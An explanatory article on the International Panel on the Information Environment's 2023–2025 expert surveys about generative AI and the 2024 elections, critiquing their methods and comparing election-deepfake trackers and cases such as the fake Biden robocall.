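# The International Panel on the Information Environment's expert surveys on generative AI and the 2024 elections

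## The panel and its first survey, in 2023

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is an independent science organisation based in Zurich, Switzerland. It studies threats to the *information environment*, meaning the people, organisations and systems that produce, carry and use information. These include newspapers, broadcasters, social media platforms, the software that ranks posts on those platforms, state media and ordinary readers. Philip Howard, a professor of internet studies at the University of Oxford, and Sheldon Himelfarb, who then ran the Washington advocacy group PeaceTech Lab, founded the panel and launched it in May 2023. The panel conducted its first survey of researchers in the field that spring and has repeated it every year since.

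The first survey took place a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT brought *generative AI* to wide public attention, and shortly before 2024, a year with many national elections. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. It can be used to make a *deepfake*, an AI-made or AI-altered recording or image that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.

Himelfarb had proposed such a body in 2021, at an online meeting of the Nobel Foundation. *With Climate Panel as a Beacon, Global Group Takes On Misinformation* (Myers, 2023) reported that he modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that has assessed climate research since 1988. By the launch, the group had more than 200 researchers from 55 countries. Unlike the climate panel, it registered as a non-governmental organisation and took no official role. Howard told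 Myers that ruling on individual false claims would be too hard for a group of scientists, so they would look for faults in the infrastructure instead, for example by auditing an algorithm for bad outcomes. Young Mie Kim, vice chair of the panel's methodology committee, said that social scientists find it harder than climate scientists to agree on common concepts and tools.

The founders wanted the panel to establish what researchers agree on, so that they could approach regulators and technology firms with one voice. Its first publications were literature reviews. The panel's researchers reviewed 4,798 peer-reviewed publications and concluded that labelling disputed content and publishing corrections had the best support, and that the evidence for taking content down was much weaker. A survey, by contrast, collects researchers' opinions rather than their findings. The launch notice, the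 Oxford Martin School's *International Panel on the Information Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023), promised neutral assessments, but Himelfarb was already saying that misinformation was "rapidly becoming an existential threat to the planet", in remarks quoted in Axios' *Worries mount about misinformation in science* (2023).

### Design and results

The IPIE surveyed 289 researchers over four weeks in the spring of 2023, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish. To qualify, a researcher had to have written a peer-reviewed journal article about the information environment. Respondents reported on the countries they had expertise in, which were not necessarily the ones they lived in. The survey covered 54 countries, with about five respondents per country. The panel published the results in September 2023 as a full report, *Trends in the Global Information Environment*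 (2023), and a summary for policymakers, *Expert Survey on the Global Information Environment 2023* (2023).

The IPIE's press release of 5 September 2023 contains the main figures:

| Finding | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information is the most important feature of a healthy information environment | 66% | All |
| Diversity of voices is a vital feature | 50% | All |
| Nobody is accountable when content moderation goes badly | 66% | All |
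| AI-powered moderation systems are poorly designed | 55% | All |
| Lack of access to platform data is the major barrier to research | 72% | All |
| Social media platforms are among the most serious threats | 33% | Experts on democracies and on autocracies |
| Politicians are among the most serious threats | 31% | Experts on democracies only |
| The information environment in their country of expertise will worsen in 2024 | 54% | All |
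| It will improve in 2024 | 12% | All |

The survey questions are known only from summaries that paraphrase them, and these summaries give neither a response rate nor a breakdown by country. The paraphrases sometimes differ. On accountability, the IPIE reported that 66% of researchers attributed problems with AI and moderation to a lack of accountability when moderation is done badly. For the same item, the French-language news site Pieuvre reported that two thirds thought the inability to hold social media companies accountable would become an even more serious problem. Only the questionnaire could show whether respondents were explaining current problems or predicting a worse one.

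The 2023 survey's missing response rate also matters, because researchers who see a crisis in their field probably have more reason to answer. The IPIE reported a 17% response rate for its 2025 survey in *Trust Under Threat* (2025). At a similar rate in 2023, about five in six of the invited researchers would not have responded. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), a smaller survey of 54 specialists, notes that self-selection in its own sample may inflate the perceived threat, and that such answers measure perceptions, not observed impacts. Both cautions seem to apply to the IPIE's figures.

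Researchers agreed most about their own working conditions, with almost three quarters naming access to platform data as the main obstacle. They agreed much less about the coming year. If the 289 respondents had been a random sample of the field, the 54% who expected a decline would carry a margin of error of about six percentage points, so it would remain unclear whether most researchers expected one. The sample was not random, so even that margin is only a rough guide. The IPIE also did not explain the roughly one third of answers that were neither "worsen" nor "improve". Those respondents may have expected no change, been unsure or skipped the question. Respondents still leaned clearly toward pessimism, with more than four expecting a decline for every one who expected an improvement.

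Experts on autocracies saw serious threats in national governments, state-backed media and local news outlets, and worried most about misinformation on gender issues. Experts on democracies were concerned about foreign interference, and worried most about misinformation on climate science and the environment. Howard thought that researchers mostly feared what directly affected them, which under an authoritarian government could be state media or a local outlet that targets academics. He added that sexual minorities are an easy target for such governments, and that false claims about climate science may be more common in democracies. If he is right, part of the difference reflects the respondents' own circumstances, and a pooled figure such as the 54% combines expectations about different dangers.

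The main finding on AI concerned content moderation, which is deciding which posts a platform removes, hides or labels. Platforms had used AI for this for years before ChatGPT. A badly designed moderation system may delete a true report or let a false one through, whoever wrote it, which is a separate problem from a fabricated recording of a candidate. The IPIE's release contains no figure on deepfakes or AI-written text. Deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation appear there only as examples of the research topics that qualified a person to take part.

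The published summaries contain no question about elections. Howard made that connection in the release, where he spoke of the many upcoming elections and referendums and of what voters would need to decide well. Pieuvre went further in its coverage and said a majority of the experts feared that the elections, the platforms' retreat from moderation and the arrival of AI could combine into a "perfect storm" of disinformation in 2024. That majority was the 54% who expected their country's information environment to get worse for any reason.

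### The founders' explanation

Howard and Himelfarb discussed the reasons for this pessimism in an early September 2023 interview, published in Foreign Press' *The Global Information Environment is at Risk*. Howard began with the platforms, especially Twitter. Under Elon Musk, the company had left the European Commission's voluntary code of conduct on disinformation and cut off data that many independent researchers and journalists depended on. Howard said that much of what the field knew came from studies of Twitter data, and that losing it had made experts "really nervous". The 72% who complained about data access give his account some support. So does Columbia Journalism Review's *Researchers under attack, as platforms cut back and AI-powered disinfo grows* (2023), which reported that by that autumn platforms had laid off many staff and American institutions were scaling back misinformation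 research under legal and political pressure.

Howard's other reason was generative AI. He mentioned deepfake videos, but he worried mainly that ChatGPT would let an ordinary person write large amounts of junk text and spread it on social media. The argument is that one person with a chatbot could now flood a platform with plausible messages, which had previously taken many writers. This is reasonable, but Howard was giving his own reading of the respondents' mood and cited no survey answers to support it.

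Himelfarb stressed that legislators and regulators had failed to use the tools they had. In the United States, the debate over Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, had gone on for more than a decade. He also pointed to governments that used false information as a weapon in other countries' elections and in the war in Ukraine.

Himelfarb suggested that a survey taken at any point in the previous couple of years would have produced much the same results. Howard agreed, and the only more hopeful period he recalled was around 2018 and 2019, when the European code seemed likely to come with fines. These recollections weaken the case that AI was the main cause of the experts' pessimism, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. If the experts were about as pessimistic before then, most of the pessimism behind the 54% came from older grievances. No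 earlier IPIE survey exists to test the founders' recollections.

The complaint about data does not clearly support the forecast. Without access to Twitter's records, researchers see less of what happens on the platform, but that doesn't mean falsehood there has increased. Independent scrutiny is arguably part of a healthy information environment, so losing it could also count as a decline. A respondent asked whether the environment "will worsen" could have been thinking of either more falsehood or less scrutiny.

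### Why the forecast cannot be scored

The expectation for 2024 has a date, but it lacks three things needed to check it as a forecast in January 2025. There is no measure of the information environment, so two observers could look back at the same country and year and disagree about whether things had got worse. There is also no *resolution criterion*, a rule fixed in advance for deciding which outcome would make the forecast right or wrong. And as far as the summaries show, the respondents gave no probabilities.

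The 54% is the share of experts who answered "worsen", not their estimate of the chance of decline. If all 289 had put that chance at 55%, every one of them would have chosen "worsen" as the most likely outcome. The headline figure would then have been 100%, the same as if they had all been certain of decline.

With probabilities, scoring is simple. A common method is the Brier score, which takes the difference between the probability and the outcome and squares it, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

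(probability − outcome)²

An expert who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The average score over many questions separates informed forecasters from those who are guessing.

Economists' forecasts are easier to check. In the ifo Institute's *Economic Experts Survey 2023 Q3* (2023), another worldwide survey of specialists, respondents expected inflation of 6.2% in 2023 and 4.5% in 2026. They gave no probabilities either, but statistical offices publish inflation rates, so anyone can later work out how far off the forecasts were.

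Earlier questions about the information environment had the same weakness as the IPIE's. Pew Research Center and Elon University (2017) asked 1,116 people whether changes that reduce the spread of lies online would, on balance, improve the information environment over the next ten years. Of these, 51% said it would not improve and 49% said it would. The question's wording is public and its deadline falls around 2027, but whether the environment has improved "on balance" depends on who is judging. The 51% is not comparable with the IPIE's 54%, because "will not improve" includes staying the same.

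A scorable question for the spring of 2023 could have used a poll that already existed. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asks people in several dozen countries at the start of each year whether they can trust most news most of the time. The IPIE could have asked:

> What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the share of adults in your country who trust most news most of the time will be at least two percentage points lower in the Reuters Institute's 2025 report than in its 2024 report?

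The two polls fall on either side of the year 2024, the threshold is fixed, and a third party publishes the answer. A question about elections and generative AI could have taken this form:

> What is the probability that, in the 30 days before your country's 2024 national election, at least two established fact-checking organisations will each publish a finding that a deepfake of a candidate was circulating on social media?

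This second question is about *prevalence*, or how much AI content there is. A "yes" would not show whether the deepfake had an *effect* on anyone's beliefs, turnout or vote. A question about effect is much harder to write, because no public body counts how many votes a fake recording has changed.

More precise questions would leave things out. Trust in news can rise while the news gets less accurate, and questions about either may miss what most worries a researcher who studies state censorship. The broad question lets each expert weigh everything they know about a country. According to *Nobel Prize Summit Fuels Initiatives to Combat Misinformation and Disinformation*, a news item from June 2023, the panel described the coming survey at its launch as one about pressing areas for policy action and further research. A ranking of worries is useful for that purpose, but it is a weaker basis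 for claims about what would happen in 2024. The IPIE itself later handled the time frame loosely. Its *Expert Survey on the Global Information Environment 2024* (2024) lists the 54% beside a new figure of 63% for those who expected a decline "in the future", with no year given.

A shared measure would remove part of the difficulty. Howard said in the interview that researchers still used different definitions of a healthy information environment, and that one of the panel's goals was to bring some order to them. The IPIE now lists a scientific panel called "Indexing the Information Environment" among its projects.

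## The June 2024 survey and its questions on generative AI

The IPIE ran its second survey in June 2024. It drew 412 researchers from 66 countries, an average of about six per country, and had 123 more participants than the first wave. The respondents worked in computer and data science, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities.

By the time of the June 2024 survey, India, Indonesia and Mexico had already voted, but the United States would not vote for another five months. Respondents' answers about harm AI had already done therefore covered events up to June, while their expectations covered the rest of 2024 and the years after it. As in 2023, the published summaries contain no question about elections and none that asks for a probability.

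Respondents ranked the owners of social media platforms, not generative AI, as the top threat, followed by governments and politicians. In the IPIE's press release, *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), Howard said that these owners, who include billionaires and foreign governments, control which content spreads and how platforms moderate it. Digital Watch's *Social media owners, politicians, and governments top threats to online news trust* listed complaints against particular companies, including that X prioritized posts by its owner, Elon Musk, and that Meta neglected non-English content.

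The release nevertheless opened by attributing the experts' expectation of decline to "the rise of artificial intelligence", although the IPIE's summary of that question mentions no cause. A respondent who expected decline because of Musk or a hostile government would have given the same answer as one who feared deepfakes.

### Harms and hoped-for benefits

Nearly two thirds of respondents (63%) said that AI-generated videos, voices, images and text had already had a negative impact on the global information environment. In response to separate questions, 63% also expected the information environment to worsen, and 63% were concerned that AI perpetuates biases, amplifies harassment and magnifies misinformation. These three groups may overlap only partly.

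The 63% who thought harm had already been done did not say how much. A researcher who found AI spam a nuisance and one who thought a deepfake had swung an election would both have chosen "negative". The question also covered the whole world, which no respondent could observe directly. Specialists on one country probably relied partly on news coverage of other countries, and by June the press had been reporting on election deepfakes for months.

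According to the IPIE's summary for policymakers, 67% of respondents were hopeful that generative AI would improve the detection of false or harmful content, help journalists, make communication across cultures easier and make reliable information more persuasive. Digital Watch gave the example of journalists using AI to search large datasets. If this 67% and the 63% who were concerned are both shares of all respondents, at least 30% were both concerned and hopeful. Sacha Altay, the report's lead author, has written sceptically about the alarm over AI misinformation.

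Respondents worried most about AI-generated video, followed by voice. Digital Watch reported that the impact was more acute in developing countries. *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a survey of 21 specialists, also found that deepfake video had the highest average threat rating, ahead of text, images and audio. But one of those specialists, an AI researcher, considered personalised persuasion by text a bigger threat to democracy, because others can debunk a fake video but don't see what a chatbot says in a private conversation.

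*Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024), an analysis for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, similarly suggested that synthetic audio might prove more threatening than video. A forger needs only a few minutes of real recordings and very little money, and listeners have fewer clues than viewers that a recording is fake. Experts may rank video first because it is the most striking kind of fake, even if it is not the most damaging.

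Jackson and Conroy's argument about local elections in the United States may also explain the greater worry about developing countries. They argued that national media would quickly expose a fake of a presidential candidate, but that many American towns have lost the newspapers that could expose a fake of a candidate for mayor. Countries with few independent newsrooms or fact-checkers may have the same problem on a larger scale.

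### The 53% and the 67%

The IPIE published two versions of the AI results in September 2024, a press release on 23 September and a summary for policymakers. The two versions differ on the next five years. The legal research site beSpacific reproduced the text of the summary.

| Respondents' view of AI | Press release | Summary for policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| It has already had a negative impact | 63% | 63% |
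| It will have a negative impact in the next five years | No figure | 53% |
| They worry about its escalating impact over the next five years | 67% | No figure |
| They are concerned about bias, harassment and misinformation | "Majority" | 63% |
| They are hopeful about its benefits | "Hopeful", no figure | 67% |

The two versions probably differ because whoever wrote the release put the figure for hope in the sentence about the next five years. The release gives no percentage for hope, the only finding for which the summary reports 67%, and it omits the 53%. Both versions could be correct if the questionnaire had a separate question on worry that happened to draw the same 67%.

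The summary is also more reliable, because the IPIE wrote it as a short version of the full report, *Trends in the Global Information Environment: 2024 Expert Survey Results*. The full report's table of answers would settle the matter. Judging by the two shorter texts, 53% expected a negative impact over five years and 67% were hopeful about benefits.

In the release, concern about AI grows from 63% for the present to 67% for the coming years, but in the summary, fewer respondents expected harm in the next five years than thought AI had already done harm. If the percentages share a base, at least 10% of the sample, or about 41 people, saw harm so far but did not predict a negative impact for the next five years. They may have expected the benefits to catch up, or they may have been less sure about the future than about the past. In a random sample of 412, a result of 53% would have a margin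 of error of about five points, so the true share expecting harm could be just under half.

In December, the Portuguese news agency Lusa's *AI-generated content has negative effect* (2024) repeated the press release's version, that 67% were concerned about the next five years. Lusa was working from a statement by the IPIE and a Portuguese member institution, so the error, if it is one, was still in the panel's own publicity more than two months later. Lusa also reported that 63% believed AI content would have a negative impact "in 2024". The IPIE's September texts give no year for that answer, and respondents who answered in June could not have known how the year would end.

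### The rise from 54% to 63%

The IPIE presented the 2024 results as evidence of growing alarm, because the share who expected the information environment to worsen had risen by nine points, from 54% to 63%. Two samples of a few hundred people can differ by several points through chance alone. The usual test compares the difference with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated both surveys with new random samples:

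√(0.54 × 0.46 / 289 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 412) ≈ 0.038

The nine-point rise is about 2.4 times its standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. If opinion among all researchers had not changed, a gap this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in 60. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is roughly 2 to 16 points. On these assumptions, pessimism had probably grown, but by an uncertain amount.

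The calculation overstates the certainty because it accounts only for random sampling error, and neither survey chose its respondents at random. If alarmed researchers were more likely to reply in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps because elections and AI were in the news, the percentage would rise even if nobody had changed their mind, and a larger sample would not correct this.

A change in the mix of countries could also explain part of the apparent rise in pessimism. The IPIE reported that 75% of experts in "global majority" countries, broadly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America, were strongly pessimistic about the future. As an illustration with invented proportions, suppose that these experts made up a third of the 2024 sample and that 57% of the others were pessimistic, which gives the overall 63%. If they had made up only a sixth of the 2023 sample, and both groups had held the same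 views then, the 2023 figure would have been 60%, so recruitment alone would have produced three points of the rise. The number of countries did grow from 54 to 66, and a comparison weighted by country would show whether the change in mix mattered.

The change in the question is probably the most serious problem. The 2023 question covered a single year, while the IPIE gave no end date for the 2024 answers. A researcher who expected little change within a year but a decline over ten would have counted among the other 46% in 2023 and among the pessimists in 2024 without changing their mind. A longer horizon could also make some people more hopeful, for instance if they expect regulation to take effect eventually, so the change probably biased the 2024 answers toward pessimism, but this isn't certain.

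Lusa's report also missed this distinction. It said the 54% had predicted worse conditions "in 2023", but they had answered in spring 2023 about the following year. The confusion probably came from the press release's ambiguous statement that 54% of experts "anticipated worsening conditions in 2023".

The 2025 wave makes a real increase more plausible. In the IPIE's *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025), 72% of 438 researchers expected the environment to worsen, nine points more than in 2024. If the IPIE kept the open-ended time horizon it used in 2024, the change of wording cannot explain this second rise, but differences in recruitment still could. In 2023 researchers qualified by having written a relevant journal article, whereas by 2025 the IPIE was also finding respondents through professional associations, academic networks and targeted invitations. Asking the same people the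 same question every year would avoid most of these problems.

### The Atlantic Council's election scenarios

Other researchers did ask experts specifically about AI and elections. At the start of 2024, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies disinformation, examined the risks to that year's elections in the United States. Its staff interviewed nine people from technology, philanthropy, academia, advocacy groups and political campaigns. They then surveyed a wider group, which rated hypothetical scenarios by likelihood and potential impact. On 31 January, many respondents discussed the scenarios in focus groups.

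Jackson and Conroy published the results in October 2024. They described the ratings mostly in words:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written clickbait sites that imitate news, known as "pink slime" | High | Moderate |
| A deepfake released shortly before the vote, an "October surprise" | High | Moderate |
| AI-made evidence of election fraud | High | Moderate |
| Election violence due at least partly to AI-borne content | High, according to most survey respondents | Potentially catastrophic |
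| Messages that discourage people from voting, sent by text or private messaging | Respondents disagreed about what AI would add | Depends on which voters receive them |
| A flood of AI-written fake registrations that overwhelms a voter-registration website | Many noted that such attacks are easy without AI | Serious for public confidence if an attack succeeded |

The deepfake rating shows why the two scales are useful. Many participants were sceptical that a high-profile deepfake would do much damage, but the scenario was still rated highly likely. These views are compatible, because a forger can easily make a fake and release it in October, but it can change the result only if voters see it, believe it and act on it. The IPIE's question about "negative impact" did not separate how likely something was from how much damage it would do.

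Participants applied the same reasoning to mass-produced text. AI makes text easier to produce, but readers have no more attention to give it. One interviewee compared it to political phone calls, which most recipients hang up on, and concluded, "That channel is clogged." Others replied that volume could matter in an emergency, when rumours circulate for hours before reporters can check them, and that very few voters might decide a close election.

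Respondents were more divided on voter suppression. One thought AI would make deceptive messages "one hundred times more believable". Another thought an office of a hundred workers in Russia or China could run the same operation without AI. They disagreed about whether such operations had been limited by the quality of their writing or by the cost of labour. If foreign operations already had enough capable writers, AI would save them money without making them much more effective.

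The rating for violence is harder to interpret. Jackson and Conroy wrote that no threat in their final chart was both highly likely and highly damaging. Yet most survey respondents thought AI-related violence likely, and the analysis called its possible impact catastrophic. The chart may differ from the survey because it also drew on the interviews, focus groups, existing research and the analysts' own judgement. By October, the analysts had also seen most of the election year. Jackson and Conroy added that election violence in the United States can start without AI.

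Participants' most widely shared fear was that people would gradually stop trusting genuine news and recordings, and that politicians could then dismiss real evidence against them as fake (the *liar's dividend*). This fear is closer to the IPIE respondents' concern about the whole information environment than to any single scenario in the table.

The DFRLab's scenarios would be easier to check than the IPIE's general questions. An observer could establish whether a deepfake of a candidate appeared in October 2024 and whether AI-written news sites multiplied. But the observer could not score the ratings precisely, because "high" is not a probability. Anyone judging the violence scenario would also have to decide how much of a riot to attribute to AI.

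## What was recorded in the elections of 2024

The IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide*, published in May 2025, reports 215 incidents of generative AI use around the 2024 elections. The search covered all 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. Other lists of the year's elections are longer. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), for example, gives a total of 72 countries. The IPIE's restriction to competitive national elections probably explains most of the difference.

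### How the IPIE counted

A *GenAI incident* is a reported use of generative AI, deceptive or not, in connection with one of these elections. Incidents included deepfakes, precision targeting of voters, coordinated campaigns and foreign interference. A team led by consulting scientist Inga Trauthig collected reports from media around the world, and a scientific panel vetted the findings. An article in the Oman Observer, *AI is starting to wear down democracy*, also lists government statements and research as sources.

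For each incident the team recorded who had used generative AI and how. They also assessed its role in campaign communication, public opinion and turnout. The IPIE published the results as percentages, which convert into approximate counts:

| Finding | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with at least one incident | 80% | 40 of 50 |
| Incidents that involved creating content, such as audio, images, video or posts | 90% | 194 |
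| Incidents with no known source | 46% | 99 |
| Incidents produced by candidates and parties | 25% | 54 |
| Incidents produced by foreign actors | 20% | 43 |
| Incidents from other sources | 9% | 19 |
| Incidents described as harmful | 69% | 148 |

The average was 4.3 incidents per country across all 50 countries, and between five and six across the 40 that had any. The incidents were more clustered than chance would predict. If they had fallen on countries at random, each country would have had a chance of e^(−4.3), or about 1.4%, of having none, and fewer than one of the 50 would be expected to have none, but ten did. Some of the clustering is because large countries hold larger campaigns, which offer more occasions to use AI. Uneven news coverage could also account for some of it.

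The 80% figure is probably the most reliable of the set. A country is counted if it had at least one incident, so adding any incidents the researchers missed could only raise the share. Removing mistaken entries could lower it, but only if they came from countries with no genuine incident.

The figures on sources are much less certain, because the source of almost half the incidents is unknown. Among the roughly 116 with a known source, candidates and parties account for 46% and foreign actors for 37%. The other 99 probably include a smaller share of open campaign uses, because a party that translates its leader's speech has no reason to hide it, while someone who forges a rival's voice does. Foreign actors could account for anything from 20% to 66% of all incidents.

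### What the count leaves out

A count drawn from published reports depends on what journalists notice. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) faced this problem in a smaller project on several 2024 elections. For DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, researchers searched news coverage with a media-monitoring tool, identified incidents by hand and counted each one once, however many articles covered it. The United States had the most relevant articles and the most incidents, and South Africa had the fewest of both. This pattern could mean that coverage drove the count, though heavier use of AI would also attract more coverage. DGAP acknowledges the selection bias but says the incidents covered by the media are arguably the ones with the most impact. This is less convincing for private messaging, where a fake can reach many voters without a reporter seeing it.

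GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warned in 2024 that news organisations would concentrate on the American, British and European votes and might neglect elections elsewhere. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, compared eight projects that tracked AI incidents and found that the global ones struggled with language barriers and needed people who understood each country's politics.

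Some uses of AI leave no public evidence for journalists to find. Linzer and colleagues report that American campaigns used AI to analyse data, write scripts for canvassers and draft text in Mexican or Cuban Spanish, and that little of this was apparent during the election. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024) says that campaigns in general adopt such tools largely in secret. The 90% share for content creation therefore partly reflects the fact that the public can see content such as videos more easily than uses such as voter data analysis.

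Counting only national elections leaves out other cases. Zommer's study of Mexico found that AI-made images and audio affected candidates particularly in local races. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, examined Brazil and Mexico and found that AI was amplifying gender-based political violence, which disproportionately targeted female and LGBTQIA+ candidates. Brazil's 2024 elections were municipal, so a count of national elections excludes them. Trackers may also miss sexual deepfakes because they handle such material cautiously. The German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation with its own tracker, relied on existing media coverage partly to avoid drawing more attention to harmful material.

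Every incident also has the same weight. A joke image that a few hundred people saw counts as one incident, and a campaign that telephoned millions may also count as one. Neither the IPIE's summary nor its press release explains how the researchers decided what counted as one incident, for example when ten accounts posted the same fake. The number 215 is a poor measure of prevalence because it doesn't show how many AI-made items there were or how many people saw them.

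The IPIE's summary refers to incidents "described as" having a harmful role, while its press release of 27 May 2025 uses both "cataloged as" and "portrayed as". "Portrayed as" suggests that the label "harmful" follows the tone of the original reports. Newspapers have more reason to cover a forged recording than a translated leaflet, so the share of harmful uses among all uses was probably below 69%. According to the release, the effect of generative AI on any particular election remains hard to measure. The release also quotes Trauthig's judgement that harmful misuse largely eclipsed the potential benefits, which is a stronger claim than a tally of media reports can support.

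CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* has since presented all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, although about 67 were not labelled harmful and many were not deepfakes of anyone.

### Other tallies

The trackers that Linzer and colleagues compared differ greatly in size, mainly because they counted different things. The technology magazine WIRED collected examples from around the world. The Atlantic Council's DFRLab recorded foreign interference in the American election, Purdue University built a database of political deepfakes, and the Abundance Institute, an American technology policy group, collected news articles.

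| Tracker | What it counts | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| IPIE | Reported uses around national elections in 50 countries | 215 |
| WIRED | Examples of AI use in elections worldwide | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes and other generative AI in elections worldwide, from September 2023 | 133 in late 2024 |
| DFRLab | Foreign interference in the 2024 US election | 90, of which 39 involved generative AI |
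| Purdue University | Political deepfakes, images altered without AI, and real material that users called fake | Over 700 |
| Abundance Institute | News articles about AI in the US election | Over 46,500 |

Purdue's last category does not obviously belong in a database of AI use, because it can include cases in which no one used AI. For example, in August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. The Atlantic Council described the episode in its October analysis. The accusation was a variant of the liar's dividend, used to discredit evidence of an opponent's popularity.

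All these projects have difficulty identifying AI-generated content. Public detection tools for images are unreliable and sometimes contradict one another, and researchers have even fewer ways to check audio and text. Purdue's team acknowledged some uncertainty in its coding. WIRED's list included a video that in fact featured a hired stage actor.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, found that error when they went through every WIRED entry for the Knight Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They judged that in 39 of the 78 cases, the person who made the item had not meant to deceive. The most common of these uses was campaigning, with 22 cases, and the apparent purpose of 19 was to improve campaign material. The rest included parodies and chatbots that gave voters wrong answers. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that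 used a politician's face. Without them, 35 of 74 cases, or 47%, were attempts at political deception.

That figure is well below the IPIE's 69%, but the two measure different things. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date harms voters even if no one meant it to, and a viewer may find harmful a parody that its maker considered a joke. The two projects also selected their cases differently, so the gap is little help in judging which figure is more accurate.

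Kapoor and Narayanan also compared AI fakes with *cheap fakes*, misleading media made by ordinary editing, staging or mislabelling. In the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the American election, cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. A database of AI incidents contains no such comparison, so readers cannot tell from the 215 incidents whether AI accounted for a large or small share of the false material in circulation.

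In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Ib Gulbrandsen, Sine Just and Chris Peters (2026) combined data from two prominent tracking projects and mapped where generative AI appeared, who used it and on which platforms. They sorted the uses more finely than harmful or harmless, into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. Their discussion focuses on two separate questions, whether the communicator is authentic and whether the content is correct. A real candidate can use AI to spread a false claim, and an anonymous activist can have an invented newsreader make true statements. In Venezuela, journalists presented accurate news through AI avatars to avoid arrest, and a simple test for synthetic faces would group their reports with the fakes.

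The typology is presented as provisional and, like the trackers it draws on, covers only uses that came to public attention. It still makes individual cases easier to compare, and the four below differ on both questions.

### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out.

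Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, was behind the call. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of it. Kramer had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software, and later said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The public did not know who was responsible for about a month, so a researcher who coded the incident in early February would have entered "no known source". By March, a researcher would have had to decide whether a challenger's consultant, apparently acting on his own, belonged under "candidates and parties" or "other".

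Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won the primary easily on write-in votes. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls cover AI-generated voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that had carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

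The call is a clear case of impostering, with a false communicator and misleading content. Its effect on turnout is unknown. Kapoor and Narayanan note that it could have worked only on people who believed the president was personally phoning them to ask them not to vote. Because the message was prerecorded, they add, a human impersonator could have made it without AI.

### Imran Khan's speeches from prison

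Pakistan's former prime minister, Imran Khan, had been in prison since August 2023 and could not campaign for the election of February 2024. In December 2023 his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), held an online rally that included a speech of about four minutes in a cloned version of his voice. The party said that Khan had passed notes to his lawyers, aides had rewritten them in his usual style, and software had read out the text. A caption identified the voice as AI-generated. The rally drew millions of views, despite disruption to social media in Pakistan that evening.

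PTI used the cloned voice again after the vote to claim victory. Its candidates had to run as independents because the party had lost the right to its election symbol, but they still won more seats than any other group. They fell short of a majority, and rival parties formed the government. Khan's popularity and anger over his imprisonment are enough to explain the result, so it doesn't show how much the speeches contributed.

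The communicator of Khan's speech was authentic only in a limited sense. The party disclosed the method and had Khan's consent, but listeners had to trust its account of how much of the text was his. The same technique also helped PTI's opponents. Shortly before polling day, fake recordings of party figures appearing to call for a boycott circulated, and PTI had to tell its supporters to ignore them. A count of incidents would include both the speech and the forgeries as synthetic audio.

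### Campaigning in India and Indonesia

India's election ran from 19 April to 1 June 2024, and 642 million people voted. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) cites projected party spending of $50 million on AI-generated content, including deepfakes of dead politicians. Prime Minister Narendra Modi used AI to translate his speeches. Candidates cloned their own voices and faces to address voters personally, and a large messaging company told WIRED that more than 50 million calls with cloned voices had gone out in the two months before voting began. That number is at least 2,000 times the highest estimate for the New Hampshire call, though the people imitated in the Indian calls had generally consented.

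Other uses were deceptive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records fake audio of at least two serving politicians and fake video of two film actors in the campaign's first fortnight. But according to the paper, the clip with the greatest political effect was a genuine recording that someone had edited. Another edit cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict Modi's victory. One Indian fact-checking organisation reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. Modi's alliance kept its majority, with 293 of 543 seats, but his party no longer had a majority on its own.

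In Indonesia, candidates paid for a service that used ChatGPT to write speeches and plan strategy. The best-known use of AI was by the campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of serious human rights abuses. The campaign presented him as a chubby-cheeked cartoon made with AI, which spread across social media, posters and merchandise. He won the presidency in February 2024 with nearly 59% of the vote. No viewer could have mistaken the cartoon for a photograph, so it would not count as harmful if the test were deception. Someone who thought it helped voters forget his record could still call it harmful. The IPIE's 69% figure depends on how reports and coders classified cases like this one.

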